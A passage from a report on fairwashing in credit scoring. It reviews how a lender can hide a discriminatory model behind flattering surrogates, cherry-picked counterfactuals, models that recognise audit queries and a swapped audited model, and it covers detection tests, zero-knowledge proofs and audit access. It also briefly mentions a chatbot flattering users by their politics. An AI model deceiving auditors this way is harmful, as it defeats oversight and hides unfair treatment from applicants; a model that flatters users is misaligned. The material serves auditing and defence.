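If the minority made up only a tenth of the applicants, the lender could hide the whole 20-point gap with a surrogate that has 98 per cent fidelity. Unfair treatment is therefore hardest to detect from fidelity when it affects the smallest groups. A real surrogate would have somewhat lower fidelity because a few simple rules can't copy a complicated model exactly.

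Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches for such surrogates. It looks for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

where error is the share of people on whom the list and the model disagree, unfairness is the gap in approval rates, and K is the number of rules. The lender chooses β, the weight on looking fair, and λ, the penalty for length. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.005, a five-rule list with an error of 0.05 and a gap of 0.16 scores 0.13. Another five-rule list, with an error of 0.09 and a gap of 0.06, scores 0.10, so the program prefers it. For each setting the program produces 50 lists, and the lender can pick from them by hand.

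The team tried this on two random forests, one trained on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 and one trained on COMPAS. For each, they picked the surrogate with the highest fidelity among those whose gap was at most half the model's. They then ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their effect on a model's predictions, on both the model and the surrogate.

| Data | Gap in the model | Gap in the surrogate | Fidelity | Rank of gender or race, model and surrogate |
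|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% | 2nd, last |
| COMPAS | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% | 5th, 13th |

The first row is more worrying than the second, which is weak evidence because no auditor should accept a surrogate that gets a quarter of the cases wrong.

Aïvodji and colleagues also fitted a separate rule list to the surroundings of each of 2,634 women and 285 Black defendants with unfavourable predictions. With the heaviest weight on fairness, they found a list for every person that agreed with the model about that person. In the census data, every such list had no gap between groups. This test is easy to pass because each list only had to match the model's prediction for one person. A list that gives everyone the unfavourable prediction would do that for all of these people and treat both groups alike.

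Their later study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), is more convincing. They capped the surrogate's unfairness and then maximised its fidelity, using four data sets, four kinds of model, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a surrogate that adds up weighted features. Its gaps are in rates of favourable or positive predictions, and the fidelities hold for all four fairness measures.

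| Data | Gap in the models | Fidelity with less than half the models' unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 16 to 17 points | over 92% |
| Bank marketing | 9 to 10 points | over 96% |
| COMPAS | 24 to 28 points | over 81% |
| Credit card default | 2 to 3 points | over 90% |

Surrogates fitted without a fairness limit had only slightly higher fidelity, so an auditor who sees 81 per cent fidelity for COMPAS can't infer that somebody has tampered with the surrogate. The credit card figures are weaker evidence, because there was almost no gap to hide in those models.

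Most manipulated surrogates would pass an audit that tested them on people whose records weren't used to build them. When the 2021 study ran this test, the surrogates kept nearly the same combination of high fidelity and low unfairness, though fidelity dropped noticeably in a few cases. Many also remained accurate when the team replaced the model. One surrogate made for a neural network had a fidelity of 95 per cent, and matched three other kinds of model on 93 to 95 per cent of people. Models trained for the same task mostly give the same answers, so a surrogate that imitates one will often imitate another. The lender can therefore often keep the same misleading explanation after updating its model.

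Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much freedom the lender had to choose a flattering surrogate. The auditor searches for the fairest-looking surrogate possible at a given fidelity. If even that one shows nearly all of the model's gap, the lender had little freedom. They found more freedom with the census data than with COMPAS. The measure doesn't show whether the lender used this freedom, but it does show how little evidence of fairness a flattering surrogate provides.

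An auditor who knows each applicant's group and decision can also calculate the model's gap without a surrogate. Surrogates are harmful when she doesn't know either the groups or the decisions, or when the lender admits the gap and uses the surrogate to argue that the reasons for it are legitimate.

### Comparing the surrogate's errors between groups

A surrogate has to make different mistakes about different groups to make unequal decisions look equal. It can reject some majority applicants whom the model approved, approve some minority applicants whom the model rejected, or do both. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for this pattern. The test needs only the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the ability to query the surrogate, so the lender does not have to give access to its model.

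For each group, the auditor calculates T, the share of people approved by the model whom the surrogate also approves, and F, the share of people refused by the model whom the surrogate approves. In our example with 1,000 applicants, two surrogates could have the same fidelity and very different errors:

| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, approves among the 300 approved | 264 (T = 88%) | 245 (T = 81.7%) |
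| Majority, approves among the 200 refused | 24 (F = 12%) | 5 (F = 2.5%) |
| Minority, approves among the 200 approved | 176 (T = 88%) | 195 (T = 97.5%) |
| Minority, approves among the 300 refused | 36 (F = 12%) | 55 (F = 18.3%) |
| Approval rates, majority and minority | 57.6% and 42.4% | 50% and 50% |
| Fidelity | 88% | 88% |

The auditor then combines the differences into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

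score = Σ r_maj × ln(r_maj ÷ r_min)

The sum runs over T, F, 1 − T and 1 − F, where r_maj is the majority's rate and r_min is the minority's. The honest surrogate scores 0 and the fairwashed one scores 0.34. If the score exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the surrogate is fairwashed.

The honest surrogate in the table also understates the gap, showing 15.2 points instead of 20. When both groups have the same T and F, the surrogate's gap is the model's gap multiplied by T − F, which here is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, so only a perfect copy would show the full gap. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely while the model is unfair. That is a little too strong, because a surrogate whose error rates differ between the groups can also show the full gap or exaggerate it. Still, an auditor should expect even an honest lender's surrogate to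 look somewhat fairer than its model.

In the experiments, the score rose as the surrogates hid more of the gap. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the gap roughly quadrupled the score. But the score hardly changed on the bank marketing data. For one pairing of model and surrogate, it averaged 0.033 with slight fairwashing and 0.036 with heavy fairwashing, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

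They also considered a lender that knows the test and searches for the fairest-looking surrogate that stays under the threshold. One COMPAS model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the lender could hide the gap entirely. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate still showed a gap of 10.7 points. The paper describes the test as robust to such an adversary, but even at the lower threshold the lender could hide half the gap.

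Lowering the threshold further would restrict the lender more, but it would also cause false alarms. For the same kind of model and surrogate, even slight fairwashing produced an average score of 0.101, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag many surrogates that conceal almost nothing. On the census data, the search for the lender's best evasion did not reach the optimum, so a more capable adversary might do better there than the published results suggest. I would conclude only that the test makes fairwashing harder.

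The test works only because the auditor gets the decisions from the complainants rather than from the lender. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its formal model, that fairwashing can't be detected without an outside reference of this kind.

### A separate reason for every applicant

Applicants get a decision and a reason, usually from a server they cannot inspect, and rarely see a surrogate for the whole model. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the server to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but makes up a different, plausible reason.

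They assume an explanation works like a rule. If the lender says "we refused you because your income is below £30,000", then it should refuse everyone with an income below £30,000. The applicant can check her own income and refusal, but not whether the rule holds for anybody else.

The lender can exploit this by making its real, discriminatory decision and then building a second model that uses only legitimate fields and gives the same answer for this one applicant. It then explains the second model instead of the real one. Such a model always exists because it has to match only one case. At the extreme, the model could refuse people with exactly her combination of legitimate fields and approve everyone else. A more natural rule would be more convincing, and Le Merrer and Trédan show how to derive one from a decision tree. A single explanation from a remote server is therefore no evidence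 that the lender did not discriminate, however sensible it sounds.

Comparing several explanations can expose the lie. If two applicants match on every legitimate field but belong to different ethnic groups, and only one gets the loan, no rule based on legitimate fields can explain both decisions. But somebody has to find such a pair, and Le Merrer and Trédan argue that this is no easier than searching the model exhaustively for a problem. A form with 30 yes/no fields allows more than a billion records. They report that in a trial with a neural network and the German credit data, an observer who compared several explanations had little chance of noticing the deception.

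The search is easier if the auditor already suspects a particular field. If she believes the lender uses postcode, she can submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If changing the postcode reverses one decision in five, she has a 95 per cent chance of finding a contradiction within 14 pairs. If it reverses one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 pairs for the same chance. The result is most discouraging when discrimination is rare or uses a forbidden field that the auditor hasn't thought of, and much less so when it is blatant. Her pairs must also look like real applications, since a model that detects test queries can treat them differently.

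Applicants could also pool their explanations. A loan to someone earning £28,000 would disprove the £30,000 rule. Le Merrer and Trédan call for collaborative systems of this kind, and for cryptographic methods that would let a server prove its explanation.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

In these cases the lender's explanation misdescribes the model, but a counterfactual explanation can mislead an applicant even when it is true. A woman who would have got the loan with a higher income and a permanent job might also have got it with a slightly higher income if she were a man. Both explanations are correct, so the lender can choose to give her only the first, which doesn't mention her sex.

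Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define when such a choice is improper. They take all the counterfactuals that the lender's models and search methods produce for an applicant and rank them by a criterion, such as changing the fewest fields. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if the lender reports it when another ranks higher. The definition needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that one counterfactual always ranks highest.

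The definition depends on the criterion, and the lender can choose that too. In their example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has five possible counterfactuals, including these two:

| What would have to differ | Fields changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The scaled distance is the straight-line distance between the two records after every field is put on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking by the number of fields changed selects the first counterfactual, which reveals that gender matters, while ranking by scaled distance selects the second. Both criteria are standard, so a lender that looks at the results and then announces the convenient criterion appears to have followed its own rules. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance.

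They ask what an auditor can find out with three levels of access:

| The auditor has | She can establish | She cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The stated model, code, random seeds and criterion | Whether each counterfactual ranks first under the stated procedure | That the lender tried other procedures and kept quiet about them |
| Only some of these | Whether the counterfactuals look like the output of ordinary runs | That the lender repeated the search until it liked the result |
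| Only the counterfactuals | Very little, unless they contradict what the lender says about its model | Almost any form of selection |

The exception in the last row can help our auditor. Suppose the lender claims to use a linear scorecard, in which a higher income always moves the score in the same direction. If the lender tells one applicant to earn more and another to earn less, the auditor can conclude that the claim is false without uncovering anything else.

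The experiments used the census data, a random forest and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. In its random mode, DiCE replaces one field with a value from another record, then two fields, and so on until the decision changes. The imaginary provider avoided every counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to rank by distance, an auditor who reran the procedure on ten people found that some counterfactuals were not the best available. When it claimed to rank by the number of fields changed, the auditor found no violations among the same ten people. A check of 100 people found 8 violations. At that rate, an auditor who draws ten people at random has a 43 per cent chance of finding no violations, and needs to check about 36 people for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

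Detection became much harder without the random seeds. The team ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, each time with and without the forbidden fields, and averaged the results over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer fields than the unrestricted one. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so chance affects the result as much as the restriction does. As a result, a cherry-picked explanation often looks no worse to an auditor than an honest one.

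Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the choice in advance. A regulator could set the criterion and the search method for a whole industry, and the lender would declare its random seeds and the number of search steps before seeing any results. This seems right to me. I would add that an auditor who can query the model doesn't need to prove cherry-picking, because she can change the applicant's gender and see whether the decision changes. Lenders also have a good reason to leave gender out of the advice they give to applicants, who can't act on it. Requiring the highest-ranked counterfactual in every letter would serve auditors better than applicants, so it would make sense to require a separate explanation for each group.

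### What readers make of a misleading explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied whether experts would trust a discriminatory model after seeing a flattering surrogate for it. They asked people from law and criminal justice about a model for bail decisions, which was a readable set of rules, some of which used race and gender. Because the rules were readable, the researchers could also show people the full model and ask whether they trusted it.

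The researchers produced the misleading explanation by modifying a program that generates nested if-then rules. It discarded every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender and gave extra credit for features people expect in a bail decision, such as previous jail time or a failure to appear in court. Experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model itself. If that figure compares shares of participants, at most about one in ten trusted the model when they saw it directly.

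The explanation did not need to be inaccurate. In the three-field example from the section on LIME and SHAP, the fields I and W together determine the group G for every real record, so a surrogate that reads only I and W can copy a model that decides purely by G. It has perfect fidelity and never mentions the group. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such cases exist, and they also give a condition for less perfect ones. A misleading explanation exists if

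L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

L is the error of the best ordinary explanation, and ε_R is how often the predictions of the best model without the forbidden features differ from those of the real one. ε_A is the extra error from keeping those features out of the explanation as well, and ε₊ is the largest error the reader will accept. If L is 5 per cent, ε_R is 2 per cent and ε_A is 1 per cent, the total is 10 per cent, and a reader who accepts 90 per cent fidelity can be misled. ε_R will be small where postcode, income and schooling nearly reveal a person's ethnic group.

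The experts apparently judged the model by whether race and gender appeared in the rules, which is reasonable for a complete description of a model but not for a surrogate. Manipulated explanations also deceived many of the 140 crowdworkers mentioned at the start of the report, who had no special training and a simpler task involving film reviews. The two experiments suggest that expertise in the subject offers little protection. They don't show whether people who know about fairwashing would do better, and auditors are more likely than judges to know about it.

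### When the provider and the reader have opposed interests

In *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argued that explanations computed for a finished model fail when the person who provides the explanation and the person who receives it want different things, as a lender and a refused applicant do. Their argument rests on the claim that no single correct explanation exists, so an auditor has nothing to check the lender's explanation against. Somebody has to choose a method, its settings and its reference data, and the lender will choose whatever suits its interests.

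Much of the evidence in this section supports the argument. In the example from Hinns and colleagues, the woman had two true counterfactuals, each the best by a reasonable standard. The 2021 study found surrogates that had nearly the same fidelity but showed very different amounts of unfairness. The argument doesn't apply to a developer who explains her own model to find its faults, because she gains nothing from deceiving herself.

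One reply is that the lender needn't be the one to choose the explanation, even if no single explanation is correct. Courts and accountants also face questions with several defensible answers, and they handle them by fixing the rules beforehand. If a regulator prescribes the method, the settings and the sample, the lender loses most of its freedom. I find this persuasive, but it doesn't show that the prescribed explanation is a good one, and a lender that knows the method in advance can build a model to suit it, like the models that fooled LIME and SHAP.

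Another reply is that some questions about a model have one correct answer, such as whether an applicant would have got the loan if her form had shown a different postcode and nothing else had changed. Anyone who can query the model can find out, and two honest auditors will agree. This is a better answer to the problem of choice, but it concedes a lot, because the auditor is now testing the model herself and the lender's explanation is at most a hint about where to test.

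A survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, goes further than the 2022 paper's title by claiming that, even without an adversary, post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model reasons in the same way about different groups. It argues that this depends on what would happen if a person's group were different, which can't be determined from past data without assumptions about cause and effect. That is correct for an auditor who has only a file of decisions. If she can query the lender's model, she can change the group field and see whether the score changes. This tells her whether the model uses the field directly, provided that the model she queries is the one that decides on loans. She still won't know whether the applicant's income would have been higher in another group, and so whether the model passes on an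 older injustice through a legitimate field.

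## Proving that the model explained is the model in use

Every defence described so far depends on the auditor examining the model that decides on loans. If the lender gives her a different one, even a sound explanation of it won't show her why people were refused. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a lender with a confidential model can also switch models for particular applicants, or change the model after the audit.

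Outside researchers have already found discrepancies of this kind. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions inconsistencies in data that Meta supplied to scientists, and a Facebook recommendation algorithm that behaved differently before and during a study of it. Neither case proves that the company meant to deceive anyone. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that auditors usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

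### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short string that ties somebody to a secret without revealing it. Suppose the lender saves its model's weights in a file and adds a long random number. It runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, and publishes the string. In practice, nobody can find a second file that produces the same string, so the lender can't later claim to have used other weights. It is also impractical to work back from the string to the weights. The random number stops people from guessing a simple model and checking whether its string matches.

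A commitment doesn't show that the lender used those weights. The auditor could check by repeating the calculation, but the lender would have to show her the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

A common illustration involves a colour-blind man with a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. A friend says the colours differ. He hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. She is right every time if the colours differ, but otherwise she has to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The man becomes convinced that the colours differ, but he never learns which ball is red.

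Modern systems replace the repeated questions with one short file that anyone can check. The statement takes the form of a program P, and the proof shows that somebody knows a secret w for which

P(x, w) = 1

where x is public. For our lender, x contains the application, the decision, the explanation and the published commitment, and w contains the weights. The program returns 1 only if the weights match the commitment and produce that decision and that explanation.

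### How ExpProof proves a LIME explanation

Yadav and colleagues built such a system for LIME. The lender commits to its model's weights before any applications arrive. It must disclose the model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its units) but not the weights. It can either publish LIME's settings or commit to them as well. Each applicant receives a decision, an explanation and a proof, which she can check on her own.

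Their version of LIME finds the linear weights w that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ × (f(zᵢ) − w · zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

where f is the model, zᵢ are the probes, πᵢ are their closeness weights, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the linear weights, which keeps the explanation short. Running this directly inside a proof system would be very slow, so the lender proves each step in a cheaper way:

1. It proves that it drew the probes at random. The lender commits to a random number in advance, the applicant sends another, and the sum of the two determines the probes.
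2. It proves the closeness weights by looking them up in a table, because proof systems handle exponential functions badly.
3. It proves that the committed model gave the stated answer to every probe.
4. It proves that the linear weights are close to the best possible ones, without repeating the search for them.

The shared random number in step 1 stops the lender from cherry-picking an explanation. LIME's lists vary from run to run, so a lender that drew the probes alone could repeat the run until postcode dropped off the list. Suppose instead that each side picks a digit and they keep the last digit of the sum. If the lender has committed to 7 and the applicant sends 5, the result is 2. Neither side can control the result, because the lender can't change its 7 after seeing the 5, and the applicant doesn't know about the 7 when she picks.

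Step 4 works because checking a solution can be easier than finding it. For this kind of problem, a second formula, called the dual, gives a lower limit on the error of every possible solution. If the lender's weights have an error of 12.03 and the dual gives a limit of 12.00, the lender's error is at most 0.03 above the lowest possible error.

The team tested the system on census income records and two sets of credit data, with 300 probes and five features per explanation. They also tried leaving out the closeness weights and drawing the probes evenly from a box instead of from a bell curve. Neither change much affected how well the explanations matched the model nearby. The team recommends bell-curve probes without closeness weights, which saves the work of step 2.

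LIME has little to explain when an applicant is so far from the approval threshold that every probe gets the same answer. Yadav and colleagues therefore adapted an older remedy as BorderLIME, which moves away from the applicant's record in several random directions, in fixed-length steps, until the decision changes. It then runs LIME at the closest point where that happened, though that point may not describe a possible person. BorderLIME's explanations matched the model at least as well as ordinary LIME's, but took about four times as long to prove.

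| Cost per explanation, neural networks | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Even with the slowest version of ordinary LIME, proving an explanation took only about 1.5 minutes and checking the proof took 0.12 seconds. The lender therefore does most of the computing, as it should. Proving 10,000 explanations at 1.17 minutes each would take one server like the team's about eight days.

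However, these models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and took 14 to 23 fields as input, which gave them between 500 and 700 weights. The random forests had five or six trees. ResNet-50, the image network from earlier sections, has about 25 million weights. The proof system also works only with whole numbers, so the team rounded the weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point. A lender would have to use the rounded model for its real decisions, and at least 1 per cent of them would change.

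### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of this kind shows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but that model may have been built to mislead. For example, the lender can commit to one of the models that fooled LIME by recognising its probes, because each has a single set of weights. Every applicant would then receive a misleading explanation with a valid proof that LIME was run correctly.

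Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a lender from training a model to produce innocent explanations. They suggest a further proof, which could show that the weights came from a stated training program. Any term that rewards innocent explanations would then have to appear in that program. They leave this proof outside the scope of their work, and add that a trustworthy explanation must also be faithful, stable and robust to attack.

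A smaller problem is that the lender can choose LIME's settings. A commitment stops the lender from changing them for individual applicants, but unless a regulator prescribes the settings, the lender can still try many beforehand and commit to those that give the most flattering explanations.

The commitment also has to be the same for everyone. If the lender gave the auditor one commitment and applicants another, each group would receive valid proofs about a different model. A public register with the date of each commitment would solve this and would also record when the lender updated its model. Finally, each applicant should check that the proven decision matches the one in her letter, because a mismatch would mean that something other than the committed model made the decision.

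### Testing answers against private knowledge

Few lenders will offer such proofs unless somebody requires them to. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that cryptographic methods are more intrusive and technically restrictive than audits by query, and have yet to be adopted. Their own method only requires the lender to answer queries. The auditor collects cases for which she already knows the right answer, mixes them into her queries and counts how often the lender's answers differ from hers.

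The idea is that faking fairness lowers accuracy. Suppose the lender approves too few people from a minority and wants to show the auditor equal approval rates. It has to change some of its answers, and many of the changed answers will be wrong. If the answers contain more mistakes than a competent model should make, the auditor concludes that the lender has manipulated them.

The auditor must keep her labelled cases secret, so she cannot use a public data set. If the lender knows the cases, it can search for a set of answers that has equal approval rates and stays below her error limit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the lender can always find such a set, assuming at least one exists. If none existed, the audit would be unnecessary, because the auditor would already know that every competent lender is unfair.

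When the cases are secret, they calculate how likely the auditor is to catch a lender that changes as few answers as possible. They treat the answers to n queries as one point in a space with n dimensions. The sets of answers she would accept as competent fill a ball of radius τ around her own labels. The sets with equal approval rates form a flat sheet at a distance δ from the ball's centre. The lender moves from its true answers to the nearest point on the sheet, and she catches it if that point lies outside the ball. If the true answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the chance of catching the lender is

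1 − (1/Wₙ) × [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ) × (1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ]

The integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and Wₙ is the same integral from 0 to π/2. The published formula subtracts the last term instead of adding it, which must be a mistake, because it gives a probability of 1.16 for n = 2 and δ/τ = 0.5. The published lower limit on the chance of detection depends on the same sign and is also wrong. In both versions, the chance is 1 when δ = τ and zero when δ = 0, because the auditor's own labels show no gap in the second case.

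For example, suppose she has 50 people from each group and knows that 60 per cent of the majority and 44 per cent of the minority repaid their loans. She tolerates 16 errors in 100. Then δ is 0.8, τ is 4 and the ratio is 0.2. With the corrected formula and the same proportions throughout, her chance of catching the lender is:

| People in the test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50 | 43% |
| 100 | 75% |
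| 200 | 96% |

These figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the lender's true answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. In 100 dimensions, more than 99 per cent of a ball's volume lies in the outer 5 per cent of its radius. The formula therefore describes a lender that already makes more than 14 of the 16 errors allowed, so almost any further change would expose it. A lender with a more accurate model could falsify more answers without being detected.

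The experiments support this. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from Minnesota census records and to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. They faked fair answers using four standard methods for making models fairer, which hid differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. They then set the error limit at the error rate of their most accurate model and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. For smiling, the difference that a company could hide fell to zero. In the other three tests, a company could still hide some of the difference even with 5,000 queries.

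Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit on them. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so the limit has to be looser, which leaves more room to cheat. An auditor who based the limit on the best available model would also accuse an honest lender whose model is only average. Good labels are also hard to find in lending, because a refused applicant has no repayment record unless somebody else lent her the money.

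### Comparing answers from two sources

If the auditor can find out what the lender decided, she doesn't need to know the right decision. Refused applicants have letters, so she can send the same applications to the lender's audit server and compare its answers with the letters.

Suppose the lender approves 60 per cent of majority applicants and 40 per cent of minority applicants. A common American guideline requires the lower rate to be at least 80 per cent of the higher one, which here means 48 per cent. To pass, for every 100 minority applicants, the lender's server has to approve 8 whom the lender really refused.

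| 100 minority applicants | Letter says approved | Letter says refused |
|---|---|---|
| Server says approved | 40 | 8 |
| Server says refused | 0 | 52 |

The server's answers look fair on their own, and only the comparison exposes the eight false approvals. If the letters are reliable, one contradiction is enough to show that the model explained is not the model in use. The auditor should concentrate on refused minority applicants, because 8 in 60 of them will produce a contradiction. She would need to check 21 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one contradiction, compared with 36 if she chose minority applicants without regard to the decision.

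Real sources are less tidy. An applicant may misremember the income she entered, or the auditor may match a letter to the wrong file. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* shows how to allow for such errors. If a comparison is correct with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, and the lender has changed a share γ of the answers, the share that disagree will be

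γp + (1 − γ)q

Suppose 5 per cent of comparisons go wrong by accident. Among 100 refused minority applicants, an honest lender would produce about 5 disagreements. Our lender has changed 8 in 60 answers, or 13.3 per cent, so it would produce about 17. If the auditor makes an accusation at 10 or more disagreements, she will falsely accuse an honest lender about 3 per cent of the time and catch the dishonest one about 98 per cent of the time. With only 50 applicants and a threshold of 6, she would still catch the dishonest lender 87 per cent of the time.

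She must estimate the rate of accidental errors without the lender's help. If the lender persuades her that 17 per cent of comparisons normally go wrong, its 17 disagreements will look ordinary. The paper proves the general case and compares this requirement with the rule that financial auditors must be independent.

Its experiment used census income records and a model that favoured men. The two sources did not share a gender field, so the experiment inferred gender from the endings of first names, with 94.2 per cent accuracy. When the server had changed 32 per cent of women's unfavourable answers, a test with 127 comparisons detected it 70 per cent of the time. The paper's formula gives a detection rate of almost 100 per cent for these numbers. This may be because the formula assumes changes among all the answers, while the simulated server changed only those for women. An auditor who used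 the formula to decide how many comparisons to make might therefore make too few.

A second source is useful only to the extent that the lender can't influence it. The paper suggests using the company's ordinary public interface, if the company can't recognise the auditor posing as a customer. Letters from real applicants avoid the risk of the auditor being recognised. Diakopoulos (2026) similarly argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that data donated by real social media users give better evidence than simulated accounts.

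Both kinds of test compare only decisions, which leaves a serious gap for explanations. A lender passes if its server returns the real decisions but attaches explanations from another model. The auditor could also compare the explanations in applicants' letters with those from the server, but a lender that gives the same false explanations in both would pass. If she runs LIME herself, she can't check the server's decisions on its probes against letters, because the probes describe people who don't exist.

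### How much access the auditor needs

Reading the model's weights would free the auditor from relying on the server's answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to her queries |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or the activity of certain units |
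| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis through an interface, without copying the weights |
| White-box | The weights, the internal activity and the ability to train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can reveal a fault but can't show that no fault exists, because nobody can try every input. A developer that knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. In their example, a chatbot might flatter users according to their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which it doesn't flatter users this way. If she has white-box access, she can also train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, she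 has stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently.

They also expect white-box access to produce more reliable explanations. It gives the auditor more tools, but earlier sections showed that a model's maker can also falsify gradients, feature visualisations and circuits. Training a model to produce innocent explanations requires code that rewards them, and an auditor with outside-the-box access to the training code might find it. The developer could hand over edited code, though, so the auditor should check that the code produces the model.

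*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends simpler audits. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and say it carries fewer risks than stronger access. They also say that the results of a query audit are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the system treats the auditor like everyone else, and a dishonest lender would avoid that.

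Companies object to stronger access mainly because a leak could give their trade secrets to competitors or put a dangerous model in the wrong hands. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think ordinary precautions can reduce it to about the level that employees already pose. The auditor can work through an interface that never releases the weights, or develop her tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. She can also work on the company's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can include penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Designing a secure interface is still an open problem, because some internal quantities would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

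The arrangements that best protect the lender's secrets give the auditor less assurance that she is testing the model in use. If she works through the lender's interface, or the lender runs her tests for her, she again depends on the lender to use the right model. On the premises, she could watch engineers copy the weights from the system that handles live applications. Access and proof therefore work best together. A commitment to the weights would let her check that the file she examines is the one the lender registered, and proofs sent to applicants would show that the same file produced their decisions.

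Without a commitment, she can run the weights on past applications and compare the results with the letters. This would expose a crude substitute but not a careful one. In the two-feature example from the section on altered models, f and f′ gave every real applicant the same score but had completely different gradients. A lender could decide with one and hand over the other, and she could not detect the switch from the letters.

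Diakopoulos argues that access should match the question the auditor is asking and be weighed against intellectual property, security and privacy. For our auditor, queries and letters may be enough to find out whether the lender treats two groups differently. If she wants to know why, and the lender has a reason to lie, she needs more access.

### What European law allows people to check

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with an explanation that seemed to be false. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. The assessment firm, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally and gave her a score indicating very good credit. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false.

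The judgment in case C-203/22 interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as giving people subject to a fully automated decision the right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A firm can't meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula, because most people wouldn't understand it. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of the woman in the case differed from the score it gave her, the firm has to explain how it reached the real result. An explanation computed on a different model would therefore breach the rule.

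But the judgment does little to help applicants discover such a breach. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for the applicant to check its accuracy. An expert had proposed giving her the formula, the values used for her and a list of scores from the year around her own, so that she could check them for consistency. The Court of Justice did not require this. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a lender can cherry-pick such counterfactual explanations without saying anything false.

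The Court's ruling on trade secrets is more helpful. A firm that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally did. The authority or court that receives the information could check the explanation against it, and the GDPR also empowers data protection authorities to demand all the information they need. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should verify that the explanation was accurate. The Court addressed only the balancing of interests in its answer, so its judgment makes verification possible but doesn't require it.

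Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation for people seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person using the system must clearly explain what part it played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so it matters most when a human makes the final decision and the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions doesn't apply. Article 86 doesn't require anyone to prove an explanation or check it independently.

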